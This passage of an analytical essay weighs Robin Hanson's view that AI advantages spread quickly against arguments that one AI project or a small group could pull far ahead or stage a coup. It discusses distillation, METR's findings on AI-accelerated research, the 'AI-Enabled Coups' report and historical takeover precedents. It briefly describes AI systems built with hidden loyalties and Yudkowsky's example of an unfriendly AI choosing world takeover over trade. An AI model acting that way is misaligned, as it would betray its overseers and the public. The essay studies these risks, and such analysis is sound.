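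Hanson's expectation has held up well so far. Leads of four to ten months are short compared with the years that separated countries in building nuclear weapons. At the world economy's present growth rate, an eight-month lead amounts to an advantage of about 3%. The same lead is a considerably larger advantage in hacking or programming, where abilities improve much faster than world output.

### Copying, and ways to stop it

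One way for followers to stay close is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think distillation has plausibly had a significant influence on what Chinese models can do. They single it out partly because they think it is fixable.

Distillation avoids the barrier Yudkowsky described in 2008. The follower can imitate the behaviour that the leader's concepts produce and form its own concepts, without having to read the leader's. Selling access to a model therefore lets rivals learn from it, much as Hanson would expect.

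But this kind of spread depends on the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The division matters for Hanson's case because a follower that depends on the leader's products might fall further behind if the leader stopped selling them, while one that could keep up on its own would still limit the leader's power.

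Governments can widen the gap through hardware, as the United States has tried to do by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation are putting pressure on Chinese laboratories, and that their models may fall up to nine months behind.

Hanson expected interdependence to hold a leader back, but it can also hold back followers, as the chip industry shows. When a few firms produce most of an essential input, a government with power over those firms can decide who gets it.

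### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Nearly all the measured gaps compare models that the public can use, but Anthropic, for one, also has models it has not released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week review of the company by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR saw internal performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

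Published lags may therefore understate the real ones. If a company uses its best model for six months before releasing it, a rival four months behind the released version is ten months behind the company, unless the rival is also holding back a better model. Outsiders also can't distil a model they have no access to. A company that stopped releasing its best models would be following much the same plan as Hanson's imaginary UberTool.

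Hanson's objection still has some force, because a company that keeps its best model private gives up sales that would help pay for the next one. If several companies keep strong models private, each limits what the others could do with a lead. But the public record might not reveal a large lead if one existed.

### Faster progress and wider gaps

There is also growing evidence that AI speeds up AI research, as Yudkowsky expected, and METR looked for this effect at Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026),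 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) might be less than a year away.

Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This hoarding suggests Anthropic thinks it knows things its rivals do not.

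OpenAI's data show a sharper change. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then began falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

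Self-improvement is one possible cause, but so is ordinary human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that one of its leaders had described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed a problem, applied a backlog of human research and used computing power it already had. The general capability indexes also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. As Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

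Even if AI is speeding up research everywhere, that alone does not favour the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both companies then double their pace. The lag shrinks to three months, because the follower now covers the same ground in half the time. If only the leader doubles its pace, its lead grows each year by twelve months of the follower's progress. The companies' relative speed therefore matters more to Hanson's argument than the speed of any one of them.

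The best evidence on this comes from nostalgebraist. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each doubled once, approximately, more than a year apart, and the frontier as a whole did not start moving four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump came from the same advance in training reasoning models, adopted later. If so, METR partly measured a follower catching up. Alternatively, Anthropic may have begun to benefit from its own AI in a way its rivals have not. It is now improving faster than OpenAI, and if that continued for several years, it would be hard to reconcile with Hanson's view.

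Companies have also chosen to share some of what they know. OpenAI published its loss figures even though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture. He thought common safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply on 4 December. A rival can learn from these curves how well a company is doing, but not how to achieve the same results.

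### What Hanson has said since 2023

Hanson restated his position in a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length. He still expected a new and much faster growth mode in the next few centuries, after a transition of roughly a decade. He also trusted competition and ordinary controls to keep the failures of AI ventures tolerable, as long as each venture was only a small part of the world.

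The post lists what foom would require. One small venture would have to find a single extremely potent innovation and stop all others from using it while its power exploded. The resulting system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and be an agent with its own plans rather than a tool. Hanson's critic answered that a superintelligence could build a productive economy from scratch and would find coordination easy. A commenter replied that this assumes what is in dispute, because a single AI would become so superior only after foom, and its later powers cannot explain why nobody noticed or stopped its early growth. The reply is sound about the growth phase, but it is weaker if the owners notice the growth and want it to continue.

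Info-Tech's undated interview *Robin Hanson* seems to be from about 2026, since Hanson describes *The Age of Em* as ten years old. He says he has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the world of emulations will be "put off for longer than I had hoped", though he still sees a substantial chance that emulations will be the first human-level AI. He expects trade, law, money and competition to last indefinitely.

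His view of the timing has therefore changed more than his view of foom. Hanson treats AIs as humanity's descendants, and compares their rise to that of farmers over foragers and industrialists over farmers. The interview's title calls AI probably the end of humanity, but this does not mean he has adopted Yudkowsky's position. The farmers and industrialists were large populations of many competing groups, and he had predicted since 2008 that a new growth mode would leave the old one behind.

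## Would exclusive strategic advice let a small group seize power?

A group can take over a country without outgrowing the world, or even that country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report published by the research group Forethought, that a handful of people, or even one person, could do so with advanced AI, even in an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, including strategy. *Strategic advice* here means help with deciding what to do, such as drawing up plans, forecasting how others will respond, negotiating and persuading. Unlike a weapon, it has an effect only if somebody acts on it.

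Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, or a developer might build systems with hidden loyalties. Both of these require an army or a government to already be using the systems. The third danger, *exclusive access*, could come earlier. It arises when one small group can use an AI capability that its rivals cannot.

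In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson separates military coups from executive coups, in which the leader already holds office. Advice seems more useful in executive coups. An office-holder has legal powers and a staff, and much of what Davidson and colleagues expect AI to help with looks like ordinary politics: winning elections, forming alliances and gradually weakening the checks on a leader's power.

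They also expect such advice to be plentiful. They estimate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030. The range is wide mostly because estimates of how much computation a brain does differ by a factor of 10,000. It is unclear how much a billion strategists would help anyone, since analysts who start from the same facts will often arrive at the same plan.

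### How access could narrow

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why fewer projects may compete at the frontier. Frontier training costs are rising about 2.5-fold a year, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. The first project to automate AI research might also take a large lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce as much progress in the four months after full automation as three years at recent rates. A follower that automated its own research four months later could make the same jump, but until then its rival would be up to three years ahead.

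The same report lists evidence on Hanson's side. It counts four groups that trained models near the top of the cost range between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups can often match a frontier model one or two years later. Thieves might also copy a model. Davidson and colleagues think these reasons are weaker than the ones for concentration. Leads measured since then have been a few months, which supports Hanson, but nobody has yet observed a race between fully automated laboratories.

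Access could also narrow inside a project. A company may keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, while its chief executive demands unrestricted use. Many researchers now need the best model to do their work. Once AI does the research, they will no longer need it, and a few executives might be the only people with access. Those executives might also conceal how good the system is.

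Hanson's argument is weakest against this kind of concentration. Two companies might have equally capable AI, with only five people at each able to use its best system. Ideas would have spread between the companies as he predicted, but the legislature would still have no comparable system.

### Hanson's reasoning applied to advice

Hanson's argument is about AI projects that outgrow the rest of the world, so applying it to political advisers is an inference from his work. The first steps of that inference are straightforward. A company can sell strategic advice like any other service, its employees can leave for a competitor, and another company's model may produce much the same plan without copying anything.

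A follower's AI adviser can be useful even if the leader's is better. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5, points out that nobody won a race for electricity or cars in a way that changed the balance of power. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. With AI, a follower two years behind has a slightly worse system, except in a very fast takeoff. On this view, a plotter with the best adviser would face ministers, judges and generals whose advisers were nearly as good.

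Advice that is nearly as good as an opponent's may not be enough in a direct contest. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about three quarters of the points, though the weaker player is not helpless. Politics probably rewards skill less reliably than chess, because much depends on luck and on facts that neither side knows. But the comparison assumes that the defenders are using their advisers and know there is a contest.

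Advice also depends on things an adviser cannot supply. A plan that relies on a particular general's obedience depends on how well someone knows that general. Carrying out the plan takes money and people, and some of those people may refuse or talk. Engelbart had excellent foresight about computing but still lost his funding.

Hanson's view that intelligence is many separate abilities also applies to strategic advice. In a 2011 post, "The Betterness Explosion", he mocked the idea of a single theory of intelligence by imagining someone who discovers a theory of "betterness". The discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, then to improve the theory, and ends up winning elections or raising an army. Hanson granted that removing a handicap can improve many abilities at once, as when a drug that dulls the mind wears off.

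If Hanson is right, a group might have an exclusive lead in forecasting but be no better than anyone else at negotiation, so the phrase "superhuman strategist" would overstate its advantage. However, his post is about how hard it is to create broad ability. The group in the coup report takes control of a system that thousands of engineers have built, partly from ideas they share with the rest of the industry. Even if such a system came from slow, collective progress, a few people could still end up in charge of it.

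### A smaller target

Hanson asks whether one project could outproduce the world, which he estimates would take about ten billion times the capacity of one person. No one is near that now. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company as much as 1%.

People who stage a coup have much less to do, because the army, the ministries and the tax office already exist and the plotters need them to obey. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. The plotters need an advantage over a few rivals inside one state, and only until those rivals give up.

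Hanson left some room for this. In "Friendly Teams", which Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted, he wrote that "small teams have at times suddenly acquired disproportionate power", though he could not recall a case in which they had done so with tools that rapidly improved each other. In a 2017 post he wrote that an AI team might overtake the world by being better than everyone else at one key task, and that this task could be theft instead of innovation. He also admitted that the usual controls on organizations sometimes fail, and gave revolutions as an example. But he was thinking of theft from the whole world, which would have to overcome everybody's defences at once, whereas people plotting a coup have to overcome only one government's defences and may already work for that government.

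How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. Astral Codex Ten concedes that America's nuclear monopoly, though brief, was long enough to win a war, and that British codebreaking machines may have tipped the balance for a while. A military coup can be over in days, so if the losing side gets an equally good adviser six months later, the winners will already be running the courts and the police, and perhaps the AI companies.

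An executive coup usually takes longer. A leader who spends several years weakening the courts gives opponents several years to obtain better advice, so Hanson's argument is much stronger here. Strategic advice seems best suited to this kind of takeover, and diffusion, the spread of an innovation to others, would also help most against it. But diffusion would help only if opponents recognized early that they needed better advice.

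### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo looked for historical cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa and Malacca for Portugal with forces of one or two thousand and gained control of much of the Indian Ocean trade. The societies they attacked were far larger and produced far more than the expeditions. Kokotajlo concluded that a modest advantage in technology and in strategic and diplomatic skill can be enough for a group to conquer a region, even if the group has far less than half of the region's wealth or military power.

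The obvious objection is that disease weakened the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and a large part of the population. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father too, and the war of succession that followed had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers with the case of Afonso, which is the most useful of the three because Afonso's opponents had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese and also had guns.

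The other objection is that the conquerors had local allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, so one could call the war a victory by a Mexican coalition with Spanish help. That makes the war a weaker example of what 500 men can do. It does less damage to the argument about strategic advice, because recruiting people with a grievance is a large part of strategy. But the allies had their own reasons to fight, and Cortés also had steel and horses, so nobody can say how much of the result his cunning explains.

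Kokotajlo also chose three successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same equipment as Cortés, and four of them survived. The cases show that a small force can sometimes defeat a much richer society without outproducing it, but they do not show how often. The Spaniards also had an advantage in the Americas that a modern plotter would lack, because their opponents had never met anyone like them.

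### Persuading people, or doing without them

Advice has to be acted on, so it matters how well AI can persuade people. Davidson and colleagues count persuasion among the abilities that would help a plotter, and note that coups often succeed by seeming certain to succeed, which discourages opposition. But an officer invited to join a coup risks prison or death and will want to know what the other officers intend to do, and a good argument cannot establish that. Strategy also requires judging which people matter, what they want and how opponents will react, and a very persuasive system could be poor at all of this.

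Leaders who need fewer people also have fewer to persuade, and the economist Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate, gives a reason to expect AI to reduce the number they need. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) distinguishes networkers, who could do their jobs over the internet during the covid-19 pandemic, from caretakers, who had to go out and look after things in person. Motors replaced muscles, and electric communication made human brains more useful, so during the twentieth century a growing share of people processed information for large organizations. Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have contributed to the spread of democracy. AI can replace the networkers, which cuts the cost of administration and could lead to larger organizations directed by fewer people.

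Myerson calls all such predictions informed speculation, and Hanson's expectations were different. In another 2017 post, Hanson argued that software tends to be structured like the organizations that make it, so a world in which software did nearly all the work might keep recognizable professions, firms, cities and nations. The two forecasts are compatible, because a ministry could keep all its departments while the number of people in it who might refuse an order fell from ten thousand to fifty. That drop would hardly matter for Hanson's argument about growth, but it would matter a great deal for a coup, because the refusals of soldiers and officials are among the main things that stop one.

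### Expecting a war

Hanson worried about what people would do if they came to believe that one side must win everything. In "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008, he wrote that any new technology can be seen as a battle, since some people gain more from it than others. He argued that once a substantial group believes it is in a total war, both it and its opponents are in one. Such a war need not start with fighting, since a group might grow quietly and turn its resources into military power only at the end.

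Hanson expected gains to spread, but he accepted that brain emulation could be an exception. If one group alone made the last breakthrough and believed it was in a total war, it might refuse to cooperate with anyone and try to turn its discovery into an overwhelming military advantage. He thought this would result from the group's beliefs as much as from the technology, and he wanted people to stop encouraging those beliefs. He added that governments have wasted a great deal on technological races because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

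In reply, Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead choosing between sharing and trading, worth 10 units, and taking over the universe, worth 1,000. It would obviously choose to take over. Human plotters also have to consider failure. Suppose that a successful coup is worth 1,000 to them, a failed one is worth −1,000, and staying within the law is worth 10. They should then attempt a coup only if they think their chance of success is above 50.5%. Exclusive advice could raise their estimate above that threshold, and equally good advice to their opponents could bring it back below. The advice might also make the plotters more realistic about their chances, which would lead some to give up.

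Carl Shulman doubted that a company would be left to make this choice. He wrote that an American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalize a private firm with such a lead. He also argued that anyone who expected emulated workers to be obedient enough to protect their human owners' wealth should accept that a government could use such workers to impose a single authority on the world.

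Nationalization would remove the threat from an ambitious chief executive, but it would give the system to people who already command an army. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against merging AI development into one government project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If Shulman is right about presidents, this advice may be hard to follow when it matters most.

### Shares and shared advisers

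Hanson proposed a commercial remedy a week later, in "Friendly Projects vs. Products". He began with the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who lend to warring nations. A banker whose nation is under threat can fight, or can buy control of the nation making the threat. Hanson thought that rival AI projects could similarly reduce conflict by buying shares in each other, merging, or agreeing to share information.

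In the same post he distinguished between whether a project is friendly to the rivals it beats and whether its product is friendly to its makers. When he asked which was the main concern about AI, Yudkowsky chose the product without hesitation. In a coup with AI advice, the main concern is whether the project is friendly to its rivals, because the adviser may do exactly what its users ask.

Cross-ownership, like the loans that Shulman discussed, works only while courts can enforce it, so it would do little to restrain people who were about to control the courts. It also does not restrain the officials in Shulman's scenario, because they have no shares for others to own.

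Sharing the advice itself looks more promising. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving the public access to AI that is good at strategy. If that is too dangerous for other reasons, they would give it to many people within the AI projects, to auditors, and to both the executive and the legislature. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar similarly suggested that several branches of government should have the best systems. Sharing access this way would deliberately create, in advance, the spread of ability that Hanson expected from trade and leaks. It would also give capable strategic advice to more people who might misuse it, so it depends on enough others having both the same advice and the authority to stop them.
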